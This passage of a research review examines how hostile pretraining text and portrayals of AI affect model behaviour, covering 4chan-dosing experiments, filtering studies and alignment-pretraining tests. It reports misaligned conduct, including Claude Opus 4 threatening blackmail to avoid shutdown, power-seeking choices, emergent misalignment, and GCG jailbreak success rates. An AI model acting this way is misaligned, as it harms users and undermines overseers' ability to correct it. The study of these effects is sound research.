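The most direct way to study hostile text is to pretrain the same model several times, changing only the amount of hostile text, and then give every version the same post-training. Each amount needs its own pretraining run, so researchers have mostly done this with small models. In their best-known result, adding posts from a notoriously abusive forum made models more toxic before post-training but, surprisingly, less toxic after it.

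### Adding 4chan posts to a clean corpus

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, pretrained several versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. Every version had the same amount of text from C4, about 20 billion tokens. They added posts from the anonymous forum 4chan at 0, 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25%, so the largest corpus had 25.7 billion tokens. The posts came from /pol/, a section that *Generative Data Refinement* (2025) describes as notorious for racist, sexist and obscene remarks. They trained each version twice with different random seeds.

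These doses are large. Mendu and colleagues' labels suggest that about 0.3% of C4's pages are hateful or violent, so even the 0% model was trained on some hostile text. If every 4chan post counts as hostile, the 10% dose is about thirty times the share in an ordinary web corpus. Li and colleagues say they deliberately exaggerated their 25% dose to make sure they found the point where adding more stops helping.

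They measured toxicity by having the models continue 3,000 prompts from ToxiGen and 3,000 from RealToxicityPrompts, then using Perspective to score the continuations from 0 to 100. Before any treatment, toxicity rose as the share of hostile text increased from 0 to 20%. The model trained with 10% scored 49.5 on ToxiGen and 46.1 on RealToxicityPrompts, compared with 41.4 and 31.2 for the clean model.

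The models' general ability barely changed. Their average over eight standard benchmarks was 51 or 52% at every dose of 4chan text. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, accuracy rose from 31.2% with no 4chan text to 32.8% at a dose of 20%, then fell to 31.4% at 25%. The models also got better at recognising toxic statements as the dose rose, which fits an earlier finding by Longpre and colleagues that filtering out toxic text makes models worse at this.

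Li and colleagues then tried several ways of making the models less toxic. They prompted the models to write respectful and unbiased text. They also steered them during generation by pushing the activations of 30 attention heads (components that move information between tokens) away from toxicity, at one of three strengths. Finally, they tried SFT on general instruction data and DPO on UltraFeedback, a public set of preference data. For each treatment, they measured the model's loss on ordinary web text, which is higher when the model predicts the text less well.

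| Treatment | ToxiGen, clean | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, clean | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% 4chan | Loss, clean | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
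| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| SFT | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

The DPO results on ToxiGen show the pattern most clearly. Before DPO, the 10% model scores 49.5, which is 8.1 points more toxic than the clean model's 41.4. DPO lowers the clean model's score by only 2.5 points, to 38.9, but it lowers the 10% model's score by 22 points, to 27.5. The model pretrained on 4chan ends up 11.4 points less toxic than the clean model.

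SFT also narrowly reversed the order. It lowered the 10% model's score by about 12 points and the clean model's by about 2, which left the 10% model 1.7 points below the clean one. With two runs per dose, that difference could easily be chance. But the original 8-point gap was gone, so on this measure the extra toxicity from 4chan did not survive ordinary post-training, the first test of durability described earlier.

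The benefit shrinks at higher doses:

| 4chan dose | ToxiGen after SFT | ToxiGen after DPO | RealToxicityPrompts after SFT | RealToxicityPrompts after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 39.3 | 38.9 | 28.0 | 29.7 |
| 5% | 38.4 | 33.9 | 26.2 | 19.9 |
| 10% | 37.6 | 27.5 | 25.8 | 13.0 |
| 15% | 37.5 | 26.9 | 25.8 | 13.2 |
| 20% | 38.2 | 29.3 | 26.4 | 16.0 |

After DPO, the ToxiGen score was lowest at 15% and higher again at 20%. With steering, toxicity was lowest at 10%, then rose but stayed below the clean model's. Li and colleagues call 10% the sweet spot for their setup, but the DPO scores at 10% and 15% are too close to choose between. They advise developers to find the best proportion by experiment.

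Steering gives the most dramatic figures, but they partly reflect damage to the model. A loss of 2.60 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among about 13 equally likely tokens. Strong steering raises that number to about 18 for the clean model (a loss of 2.88) and 25 for the 10% model (3.23). A model may score as less toxic partly because it writes less coherently.

Comparing the two models at a similar loss is fairer. Medium steering of the 10% model gives a loss of 2.85 and a ToxiGen score of 8.2, while strong steering of the clean model gives a loss of 2.88 and a score of 19.8, so the 10% model keeps a clear advantage. That advantage disappears on RealToxicityPrompts, where the 10% model scores 14.3 and the clean one 13.3, possibly because Li and colleagues trained their toxicity probes on ToxiGen statements. If they took their steering directions from the same probes, steering would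 work best on ToxiGen.

The DPO result is more convincing because it appears on both sets of prompts and DPO adds almost no loss. But DPO barely improved the clean model used for comparison, and post-training that worked well on both models might leave no gap between them.

Li and colleagues also attacked the models with GCG, a method that searches for strings of text that get a model to comply with harmful requests. Without steering, the attack succeeded on 80% of 200 requests for the clean model and 82% for the 10% model. With strong steering, it succeeded on 46% for the clean model and 38.5% for the 10% model. That gap of 15 requests is about one and a half standard errors, so it is weak evidence that 4chan text made the steered model harder to attack.

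### Why hostile text might make toxicity easier to reduce

Li and colleagues' explanation starts with how neural networks store concepts. A model's activations at any point are a list of numbers, which can be treated as a position in a space with one dimension per number. Many concepts seem to correspond to directions in this space, so that moving the activations in one direction makes the text more formal, for example, and moving them in another makes it more toxic. If a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, the directions cannot all be at right angles to each other, so some must overlap, which researchers call superposition.

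Steering is less precise when the directions for two concepts overlap. If the direction for toxicity has an overlap of 0.8 with the direction for informal speech, pushing the activations 10 units away from toxicity also pushes them 8 units away from informality. A direction estimated from a limited set of contrasting examples can also be contaminated by anything else that tends to occur with the concept in those examples (*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, 2026).

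Li and colleagues define the entanglement of a concept i as its largest overlap with any other concept:

E_i = max |v_i · v_j|, over all j ≠ i,

where each v is a direction of length 1. Entanglement is 0 if the direction is at right angles to all the others, and 1 if it coincides with another one or points exactly the opposite way.

Geometry sets a minimum for the largest entanglement among N concepts in M dimensions. If each direction's overlap with itself is included, the squares of all the overlaps must add up to at least N²/M. The overlaps of directions with themselves contribute N, which leaves at least N²/M − N for the N(N − 1) ordered pairs of different directions. The average squared overlap is therefore at least (N − M)/((N − 1)M), and the largest overlap cannot be smaller than the square root of this average:

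max E_i ≥ √((N − M) / ((N − 1)M)).

To see how training data affects entanglement, the researchers trained a toy model with four dimensions on sequences generated by three simple random processes. Each process had four states, so there were twelve features. With N = 12 features and M = 4 dimensions, the minimum is √(8/44), or about 0.43. The researchers made one process rarer than the others, varied how rare it was, and trained the model ten times on each dataset.

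Features from the two common processes had an entanglement of about 0.8, well above the minimum. Features from the rare process were more entangled at first, but their entanglement fell sharply towards the level of the common features as the model received more examples of them. Giving a rare feature its own direction improves a model's predictions only slightly, because confusing that feature with something else seldom causes an error.

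On this account, toxicity is rare in a filtered corpus and shares directions with more common concepts, so suppressing it also disturbs those concepts. Adding 4chan posts would lead the model to represent toxicity more separately, and post-training can then reduce it more precisely.

Li and colleagues looked for signs of this in the real models. They ran 8,960 ToxiGen statements through the clean model and the 25% model, and trained a separate probe on each attention head to predict whether people had judged a statement toxic. Average probe accuracy was 0.67 to 1.18 percentage points higher in the 25% model (95% confidence interval), and more of its heads had unusually high accuracy. The team also listed the 50 vocabulary tokens closest to each model's toxicity direction. About 6 tokens on the clean model's list were toxic, compared with 11 on the list for the model trained with 4chan text.

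*On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) provides independent evidence that frequency matters. Merullo and colleagues studied factual relations, such as the one between a country and its capital. The more often the two terms had appeared together in pretraining, the better a simple linear rule captured the relation inside the model. The finding is a correlation and concerns facts rather than tone, but it held at every stage of pretraining.

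### Does the explanation fit the results?

The steering results don't fit this explanation well. If toxicity overlaps less with other concepts in the 10% model, steering at a given strength should raise its loss less than the clean model's. Instead, medium steering raised the 10% model's loss by 0.23 and the clean model's by 0.12, and strong steering raised them by 0.61 and 0.28. The same setting may push the 10% model harder, which would explain some of the difference, but the losses don't show the precision that the explanation predicts.

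The probe results don't settle the matter either. Li and colleagues measured entanglement only in the toy model. In the language models they measured probe accuracy, and a probe can classify statements accurately using a direction that still overlaps heavily with other concepts. They also probed the 25% model, although steering worked better at 10%. If steering depended only on how clearly the model represents toxicity, toxicity after steering should have kept falling as long as the representation improved. Perhaps 4chan text makes toxicity easier to reduce but also makes the model more toxic before steering.

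More frequent features may not always get more separate directions. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) studied a small network that compressed word data into 800 dimensions and then reconstructed it. The 522 most frequent words shared directions in a pattern that reflected which words tended to occur together, while the other 4,073 did not. Overlap can therefore help a network when concepts are related, as toxicity and informal speech surely are on 4chan.

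It is also uncertain whether these results hold at larger scale. Olmo 3 7B had well over 200 times as much pretraining text as these models, which scored only a few points above chance (25%) on MMLU. Li and colleagues kept the amount of clean text fixed, so the number of 4chan tokens and their share of the corpus rose together, and we can't tell which of the two gives toxicity a clearer direction. If the number matters, large models may already have more than enough hostile text, since the earlier estimate of 18 billion hostile tokens for a corpus the size of Olmo 3's is about three times the largest amount of 4chan text tested here. In that case, adding more would have the drawbacks without the benefit.

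The experiment also lacked a control corpus matched for style, such as the same amount of text from a civil forum. Such a control would have shown whether hostility mattered or whether any conversational text would have made the models respond better to DPO. And since all the scores came from Perspective, the models may have learned to avoid the open abuse it detects while keeping the kinds of prejudice it misses.

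Li and colleagues did not train the models further after SFT or DPO to see whether toxicity returned. This test matters more here than in most studies because they attribute their results to the 4chan models' clearer internal representation of toxicity. A representation that makes toxicity easier to subtract might also make it easier to add back. If so, fine-tuning by a customer could make the 10% model more toxic than the other model, even if it was less toxic at release.

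### Deleting toxic sentences from a small corpus

Trhlik and colleagues removed hostile text instead of adding it, and the amount in their corpus was more realistic. Their classifiers flagged 3.39% of the sentences in the 100-million-word corpus as toxic or hateful. They read 200 of the flagged sentences and judged the vast majority to be toxic. Their models are small relatives of BERT, which learn to fill in hidden words rather than predict the next one. Each takes about 30 hours to train on a single graphics processor.

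The outcome measured was social bias, which, unlike toxic output, is a different kind of thing from the hostile text in the training data. Two benchmarks, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, pair stereotyped sentences with matching ones that contradict the stereotype. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model assigns a higher probability to the stereotyped sentence, so 50 means no preference.

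Deleting all the toxic sentences clearly reduced bias and slightly reduced language ability. To check whether the smaller corpus was responsible, the researchers trained another model after deleting the same number of harmless sentences. That model lost about as much language ability, but its bias did not fall as much. This control, which few experiments in this field include, gives good reason to think that the content of the deleted sentences mattered.

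Rewriting the toxic sentences worked less well than deleting them. Llama-3.3-70B, a much larger language model, reworded each one without changing its meaning. Language ability improved slightly, but bias fell surprisingly little. Trhlik and colleagues suggest that the rewritten sentences may have introduced Llama's own style and biases. A simpler possibility is that preserving the meaning also preserved the stereotypes, since an insult about women drivers still expresses a stereotype when it is reworded politely.

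This also suggests that the deletion control was imperfect. Toxic sentences probably mention women, ethnic minorities and gay people more often than harmless sentences do, so deleting them also removes many mentions of these groups. Deleting harmless sentences about the same groups would have been a closer comparison.

Other research has had more success with rewriting. The method in *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) rewrites only the toxic parts of a corpus, and it reduced GPT2-XL's probability of toxic output from 0.42 to 0.18. However, GPT2-XL is an older model that OpenAI had already pretrained, so this result is weak evidence about training from scratch. The study also measured toxic wording, which is what the method removes. A model could stop using slurs and keep its stereotypes, so the two findings on rewriting are compatible.

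The BabyLM models were too small for realistic tests of behaviour, and they had no post-training. The researchers did not repeat the toxicity experiment with several random seeds, so the size of its effect remains uncertain. They did so only for a separate experiment on gender balance, where the results varied little. The study supports a link between toxic text and stereotyping in pretrained models, but it cannot show whether post-training would have closed the gap in stereotyping, as SFT closed the toxicity gap in the 4chan experiment.

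### Larger models trained on filtered text

Several teams have trained larger models with and without harmful text, but none varied the amount of unlabelled hostile text and then measured hostile speech after DPO. Li and colleagues' central result therefore still depends on their own two runs at each amount. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda, describes the wider evidence as mixed, with harmful pretraining data sometimes improving safety and sometimes reducing it.

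In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) rated web text for harmfulness from 0 (safe) to 5 and trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different selections of it. After post-training that included examples of refusals, the models complied with almost no harmful requests. The researchers therefore compared them after further fine-tuning on school mathematics, which tends to weaken refusals. Filtering then appeared to have made the model less safe, because the model pretrained only on text rated 0 complied with 43.8% of harmful requests, compared with 38.8% for the model pretrained on unfiltered text.

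The next step in the same experiment weakens the case that hostile text itself helped. Maini and colleagues added rewritten versions of moderately harmful pages that explained why the material was dangerous or hurtful. Compliance fell to 33.6%, lower than with the original pages. Adding examples of refusals and moral lessons to pretraining lowered it further, to 20.0%. The strictly filtered model may have done worse because it lacked knowledge of these subjects, which it could have gained without training on abusive text.

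A follow-up by some of the same researchers points in a similar direction. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained models of the same size on 600 billion tokens, more than twenty times as many as in the 4chan experiment. They introduced rewritten harmful pages and refusals at the start, after 20% or 60% of training, or never. In some runs, they also inserted a warning tag into harmful text. With ordinary sampling, the base models trained only on safe text were the least safe.

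Sam and colleagues also found that linear probes separated harmful from safe text more cleanly when this material came earlier, especially when it included the tags. This fits the idea that exposure improves a model's representation of harm. But the harmful material always came with a rewrite, a refusal or a warning tag, so the study shows that models benefit from harmful content when it comes with some guidance. It doesn't show that they benefit from raw abuse.

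Filtering is also limited because models can work out harmful information from harmless text. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained small models on an invented world of drugs and their effects. They removed every statement that named a drug as a way to cause a given harm, but kept ordinary warnings about side effects. After fine-tuning on harmless data, the models still answered 43.2% of requests for ways to cause harm, because they could reverse the warnings. Removing the warnings as well brought this close to zero, but lowered accuracy on safe questions from 73% to 54%. The result applies to dangerous facts, and it is not obvious that a model could work out how to be contemptuous in the same way.

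Other work favours suppressing toxic text. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) presents a method that estimates which training tokens contribute most to a model's toxicity and reduces their influence during training. It made models up to ten times less toxic than untreated ones, and up to three times less toxic than DPO and similar methods did. This is consistent with the 4chan experiment, in which base models became more toxic with every increase in the share of 4chan text, up to 20%. The two lines of work differ over which stage of training should deal with toxicity. Applying DPO to a model trained with IF-GUIDE's method would test whether it responds as poorly as Li and colleagues' clean model did.

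In the largest comparison, filtering harmful text from pretraining did not noticeably change which values models prioritised. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, trained models with 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens, of which a classifier marked 5.5% as harmful. For the filtered version, they left the harmful documents in place but did not train the model to predict them, so the two runs matched batch by batch. After identical supervised fine-tuning, they gave both models moral dilemmas and used their choices to rank sixteen values. Both models favoured learning and creativity.

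The result is useful because the amount of harmful text was close to what a real web corpus contains. But it only partly tests hostility, since the classifier marked many kinds of harmful content, and a model's choices in dilemmas are weak evidence of how it speaks to people. Minder and colleagues also note that their findings come from one configuration and random seed. The experiment could have missed a small effect on hostile behaviour, but a large change in the model's values from this amount of harmful text looks unlikely.

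## Experiments that change what the training text says about AI

Pretraining corpora contain many politely written articles about AI systems deceiving their makers and trying to seize power, as well as plot summaries of films about murderous computers. According to the hypothesis of self-fulfilling misalignment, a model trained on such text may behave like the AIs it describes once developers tell the model that it is an AI. ("Misaligned" describes behaviour that goes against what developers and users want, such as lying or resisting shutdown.) The researcher Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout (2025), named the idea in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models*.

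Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* describes role-play as one possible mechanism. If a prompt resembles the opening of a story about a scheming AI, the model may continue the story by writing an AI that schemes.

These experiments are the closest counterpart to cultivation theory in research on language models, because they concern how a group is portrayed rather than the tone of the text. But the model belongs to the group being portrayed, and the hypothesis predicts a change in its own choices as well as in what it has learned about AIs.

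### Four corpora

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the first controlled test. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining, and varied what the text said about AI.

The unfiltered corpus was ordinary web text. For the filtered corpus, the team removed documents that mentioned AI terms such as "LLM", AI companies, or fictional machines such as HAL 9000. They also removed documents that combined a word like "robot" with a word like "kills". This removed 9.3% of the pretraining data, which they replaced with more text from the remainder.

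The other two corpora were unfiltered text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the tokens. These documents showed AIs misbehaving in the negative corpus and behaving well in the positive one. Language models wrote them as news articles, research papers, lecture transcripts, science fiction and other formats.

The researchers tested the models on 4,174 scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one scenario, an AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the scenarios from texts about AI safety. For each of the 2,671 scenarios based on articles and podcasts, the team generated about 2,800 positive and 2,800 negative documents. They generated none for the 1,503 scenarios based on a textbook, to see whether any effect carried over to questions the documents did not cover.

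The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices. The post-training figures come from models with an instruction to be "helpful, honest, and harmless".

| Corpus | Articles, base model | Textbook, base model | Articles, after post-training | Textbook, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7 | 39.6 | 33.5 | 31.3 |
| Filtered | 30.9 | 21.7 | 27.7 | 23.1 |
| Negative, throughout | 50.8 | 40.1 | 20.9 | 14.5 |
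| Negative, midtraining only | 67.2 | 59.8 | 42.3 | 38.0 |
| Negative, at the very end | 73.5 | 67.9 | 42.6 | 38.1 |
| Positive, throughout | 9.2 | 5.9 | 9.3 | 7.1 |
| Positive, midtraining only | 6.0 | 4.3 | 13.8 | 13.3 |
| Positive, at the very end | 0.9 | 0.6 | 9.4 | 8.7 |

On the article questions, the base models chose the misaligned action 45% of the time with the unfiltered corpus, 31% with the filtered one, 51% with the negative one and 9% with the positive one. On the textbook questions, the figures were 40%, 22%, 40% and 6%. The positive documents therefore also reduced misaligned choices in scenarios they did not describe. Negative documents throughout training slightly raised the rate on the article questions but not on the textbook questions.

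A model that picked at random would score 50%. The unfiltered model had only a weak preference for the aligned action. Including negative documents throughout training removed that preference on the article questions but did not make the model prefer misbehaviour.

Filtering lowered the score by 14 points on the article questions, which suggests that ordinary web text about AI does some harm. But the filter was deliberately broad and removed neutral technical pages along with stories about killer robots, so the result can't show which mattered. It also gives no good estimate of how much ordinary web text portrays AI negatively, except that the share is probably well below 9.3%. On personality questionnaires, the filtered model's answers were closer to random, which Tice and colleagues think reflects a poor understanding of how an AI should behave.

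### Late text had a larger effect

The researchers also trained models that saw the synthetic documents only in midtraining, or only in an extra billion tokens of training after it, half of which were synthetic. Either way, the model saw about 500 million synthetic tokens, roughly a tenth as many as a model that saw them throughout.

Adding documents at the very end of training affected the base models more than including them throughout, even though it used fewer documents. Negative documents at the end raised misaligned choices to 74%, which shows a clear preference for misbehaviour, whereas the 51% from negative documents throughout does not. Positive documents at the end lowered the figure to about 1%.

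This is hard to reconcile with the slow accumulation Gerbner described. In these base models, the timing of the text mattered more than the amount. Hostile or alarming pages scattered through trillions of tokens may therefore affect behavior less than the same pages in a short final stage of training, where developers already choose their data carefully.

### What post-training changed

All the models then went through the same post-training, adapted from Olmo 3's, with SFT on 2.15 million conversations and DPO on about 270,000 preference pairs. The model with positive documents throughout kept its advantage, choosing the misaligned action 9% of the time compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. The filtered model chose it 28% of the time, so its advantage over the unfiltered model shrank from 14 percentage points to 6.

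The model with negative documents throughout fell to 21%, below both the unfiltered and filtered models. Tice and colleagues suggest that this result resembles the 4chan experiment, in which early exposure to bad text made the bad behaviour easier to train away.

The other two negative models, which saw the negative documents late, do not follow that pattern. They scored 42 to 43% after post-training, about 9 points worse than the unfiltered model. For the model that saw the documents at the very end, the gap was 29 points before post-training, so about a third of it remained. This is the experiment's clearest evidence that negative portrayals of AI can leave a tendency that ordinary post-training does not remove.

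The late dose may have been too small to make the behaviour easy to correct. But the low score of the model trained with negative documents throughout may also be a quirk of one training run. Its misalignment had already fallen sharply early in midtraining, although the share of negative documents had not changed, and the researchers could not explain why.

The results without the "helpful, honest, and harmless" instruction test the hypothesis more directly. Telling the unfiltered model "You are an AI assistant" raised its misaligned choices on the article questions from 35% to 41%, but barely changed the filtered model's score, from 30.8% to 31.4%. One would expect this if calling a model an AI brings out what it learned about AIs from its training text. However, the label made no difference to the model trained with negative documents throughout, which had seen the most text about bad AIs.

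### Further training, harmful examples and ability

Tice and colleagues tested whether suppressed tendencies would return by training the finished models on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python programming. The models' misalignment stayed close to its level after post-training. An earlier draft of the paper had reported that the unfiltered and negative models returned to their base-model levels in a shorter test, but the team dropped that claim after repeating the test with more data and a slightly different mix.

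The longer test is evidence against masking, although it covers only one kind of further training. The team did not look inside the models for traces of the tendency, but it released the models so that others can.

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad answers can make it misbehave much more broadly, an effect called emergent misalignment. The researchers fine-tuned their four main models on deliberately harmful examples of bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. All four models became broadly misaligned, and no corpus gave consistent protection. After fine-tuning on the financial advice, the model trained on positive documents recommended "absolute censorship" when asked what it would do as ruler of the world.

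One possible reason is that emergent misalignment draws on portrayals of villains in general. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) links the internal features involved in emergent misalignment to pretraining-style text about villainous characters and domination. Most of that material would remain if one percent of the training text were about well-behaved AIs.

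Training on the positive documents modestly reduced ability. Average accuracy on seven benchmarks was 49% for the unfiltered model, 48% for the filtered one, 45% with positive documents throughout training and 47% with positive documents late in training. One of the largest drops was on PIQA, a two-choice test of everyday physical reasoning, from 66% to 55%. Negative documents throughout training lowered the PIQA score to 54%, so the favourable portrayal of AI is unlikely to be the cause. The cause may be the amount of synthetic text added, or the difference may be due to chance.

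### How strong is the evidence?

Tice and colleagues trained each model only once, because a full run took about 20,000 GPU hours and cost roughly $35,000. They cite other research that found training fairly stable across random seeds, and they averaged their results over eight versions of each prompt. But the 6-point difference between the filtered and unfiltered models after post-training could still be due to chance.

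The evidence that positive documents help is much stronger. The researchers trained six models with them, using filtered or unfiltered text and inserting the documents at one of three points. After post-training and with the same instruction, all six models chose the misaligned action between 7% and 14% of the time on the article questions. The runs were not fully independent, because some shared a pretraining checkpoint.

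A more serious problem is that the training documents closely resembled the test, because the researchers generated them from the article questions. The textbook questions partly address this, but the same model wrote both sets, in the same two-option format and about similar dangers. The models may have learned which option a story about a good AI would favour without becoming more honest in a long conversation.

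Results from two other sets of documents support this worry. One set consisted of public-domain novels rewritten to include a kind AI, such as *Huckleberry Finn* with a cheerful AI companion. The other contained stories about a virtuous character whose name was a new token, and the researchers then told the model that it was that character. Both worked much less well than documents about the tested dilemmas. The team thinks this may be because so much of a novel is plot and scenery, or because the dilemma documents were so similar to the test.

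The personality results also suggest a narrow effect. Positive documents lowered the base model's scores for Machiavellianism and psychopathy but hardly changed its scores on the five standard personality dimensions. Post-training removed most of the differences in the darker traits. The experiment did not measure whether any of the models were rude or contemptuous in conversation.

The post-training may also have been poorly suited to counteracting the effects of pretraining. Its safety examples, taken from Olmo 3's data, mostly concerned toxic content and requests for dangerous help, while the test concerned deception and the pursuit of power. Tice and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch and the absence of reinforcement learning. In their comparison with other developers' models, Olmo 2 7B scored 8% and Olmo 3 7B scored 13% on the article questions with the same instruction, without training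 on any of these documents. Those models differ from the experimental ones in many ways, but ordinary training can evidently produce the same low scores.

### Tests with reinforcement learning and larger models

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* repeated part of the experiment with three versions of a model similar to o4-mini, one of the company's 2025 reasoning models. After pretraining, one version was trained on about 340 million tokens of the positive documents, another on the same amount of the negative ones, and the third on neither. All three then went through SFT and reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and reasoning, but no safety training, which might have hidden the effect.

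On the original two-option questions, the three models still ranked in the predicted order, with the positive one best and the negative one worst. But the differences were smaller than in the original experiment, and even smaller on the textbook questions.

The order disappeared in more realistic tests. OpenAI's seven chat tests covered behavior such as removing safety checks and deception in conversations based on real ChatGPT use. The positive and negative models scored about the same on five of them. The positive model did better on a blackmail test, and the negative model did better on a test of concern for people's long-term well-being. All three models had similar average scores when they acted as agents, in tests of behavior that included secretly breaking rules and cheating on impossible programming tasks.

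With either set of documents, the model did as well as or better than the untreated one on every chat test. OpenAI suggests that training on stories about AI misbehaviour may make the subject more salient, whether the AI in the story behaves well or badly, and so help the model learn good behaviour during reinforcement learning. The effect might also come from greater awareness of being tested, which OpenAI did not control for. Either way, the experiment gives little reason to think that negative portrayals alone make a reasoning model behave worse in practice.

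Other work suggests that the effect depends heavily on later training. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on documents about compassion for animals. One experiment compared documents that presented compassion as typical of AI assistants with documents that promoted animal welfare without mentioning AI. The documents about AI assistants made the model more compassionate. This comparison helps separate the effect of describing AIs from the effect of discussing animal welfare.

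In a separate experiment, a model trained on such documents scored 77% on a test of compassion, compared with 40% for one trained on question-and-answer examples. After 2,500 samples of ordinary fine-tuning, the scores were 48% and 42%. After 5,000, the advantage had gone, with scores of 52.2% and 51.7%. Brazilek and Tidmarsh note that they started this experiment from a model that was already an assistant, while Tice and colleagues started from base models, which may explain why only Tice and colleagues found a lasting effect.

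Anthropic has reported more durable benefits from documents that explain a model's intended values. When researchers trained a model on 41 million tokens of these documents before fine-tuning, it misbehaved less than with fine-tuning alone, at every amount of fine-tuning tested, from 1,250 to 80,000 examples. The main comparison used four training seeds. However, the documents and the fine-tuning encouraged the same kind of behavior.

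In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a world in which AI dispatchers assign crews to trading ships. They trained some models on documents about dispatchers that follow a fairness charter, and others on documents about dispatchers that maximise profit. They then fine-tuned the models on 8,192 assignments in which both policies led to the same choice.

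A 110-billion-parameter model trained on 190 million tokens about the charter followed it 90% of the time when the charter and profit later called for different choices, while a model trained on the profit documents chose profit 92% of the time. So descriptions of how AIs behave can determine what a model does when its fine-tuning doesn't settle the choice.

The influence was easy to override. Replacing 164 of the 8,192 examples with ones that favoured profit reduced charter-following from 90% to 13%. Similar contrary examples reduced the profit model's profit-seeking from 92% to 46%. With a different model, the charter documents raised charter-following by 34 points over a control after SFT, but by only 8 after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. Most of these results come from single runs, but the reversals were large and appeared across several model sizes.

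If bad portrayals work the same way, a small amount of post-training that directly contradicts them should overcome them, without necessarily removing them. The model that had switched to profit retained its knowledge of the charter and endorsed it in conversation about as often as before. Other models quoted the charter in their reasoning, then chose profit. Baines and colleagues therefore concluded that a model's statements about its values were a poor guide to its choices.

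### Did stories about AI teach Claude to blackmail?

In fictional tests, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 sometimes threatened to reveal an engineer's affair to avoid being shut down. In May 2026, Anthropic said the original source of this behaviour was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation" (Gulf News, *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*). The company added that its post-training at the time had made the behaviour neither worse nor better.

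*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gives a more cautious technical account. The researchers considered whether post-training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour or had failed to cover the situation. Claude 4's safety training consisted mostly of ordinary chats, while the tests had it act on its own with tools. The researchers concluded that, without relevant training, the model fell back on what pretraining had taught it about AIs in dramatic stories, and that it "most likely" learned this from science fiction.

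In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, perhaps because its safety training was partly tied to that name. Training a base model on 14 million tokens of stories about admirable AIs reduced misbehaviour, although the stories did not describe the test situations. Training on a larger set of stories and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of the values it wants Claude to have, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The benefit of the constitution documents persisted through reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness.

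This makes a gap in safety training a convincing explanation, but the role of science fiction is less certain. Good stories could reduce blackmail even if bad stories about AI had not caused it. The model could also have learned blackmail from the many human characters who use it to save themselves. A direct test would require retraining Claude without the negative portrayals of AI. The nearest substitute is the filtered model from *Alignment Pretraining*.

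Anthropic's success with good stories also conflicts with OpenAI's weak results, but the two companies tested different things. Anthropic's documents described a particular character and the reasons for its choices, and its later training also rewarded harmless behaviour. OpenAI used documents about various fictional AIs, then trained on mathematics, programming and reasoning.

The forum post *Alignment pretraining could backfire* argues that synthetic stories could do harm. Capable models may notice that nothing else in the corpus refers to the stories, recognise them as fabricated, and come to distrust the people who wrote them. A reply to the post proposes telling models that the stories are synthetic. It cites a 2025 study by Slocum and colleagues in which the reliability of a document's source made little difference to how well such training worked. This suggests that disclosure would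 do little to weaken the training, but the study doesn't establish how a more capable model would react.

AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* doubts that portrayals of AI matter much, arguing that pretraining influences a model's alignment much less than post-training does. Claude mostly behaves like the assistant Anthropic trained it to be, and shares the company's interest in altruism and animal rights, even though most people who write online care less about either.

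This is compatible with Anthropic's account, which concerns situations that post-training had not covered. Anthropic also found that a small amount of post-training can greatly reduce misbehaviour in such situations. Kutasov and colleagues fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on 3 million tokens of conversations in which it advised users facing ethical dilemmas. The model's rate of misbehaviour across tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime fell from 22% to about 1%.

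## Experiments that feed social media posts to finished models

Even a modest pretraining run can cost tens of thousands of dollars, so many researchers take somebody else's trained model and train it further on social media posts. They call this continued pretraining when the model still learns to predict the next token of plain documents. A university group can afford it, but the posts come after post-training and can directly undo its effects. Late text had a much larger effect than early text in Tice and colleagues' experiment, so these studies probably exaggerate what the same posts would do early in pretraining.

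### GPT-4chan and the partisan models of 2023

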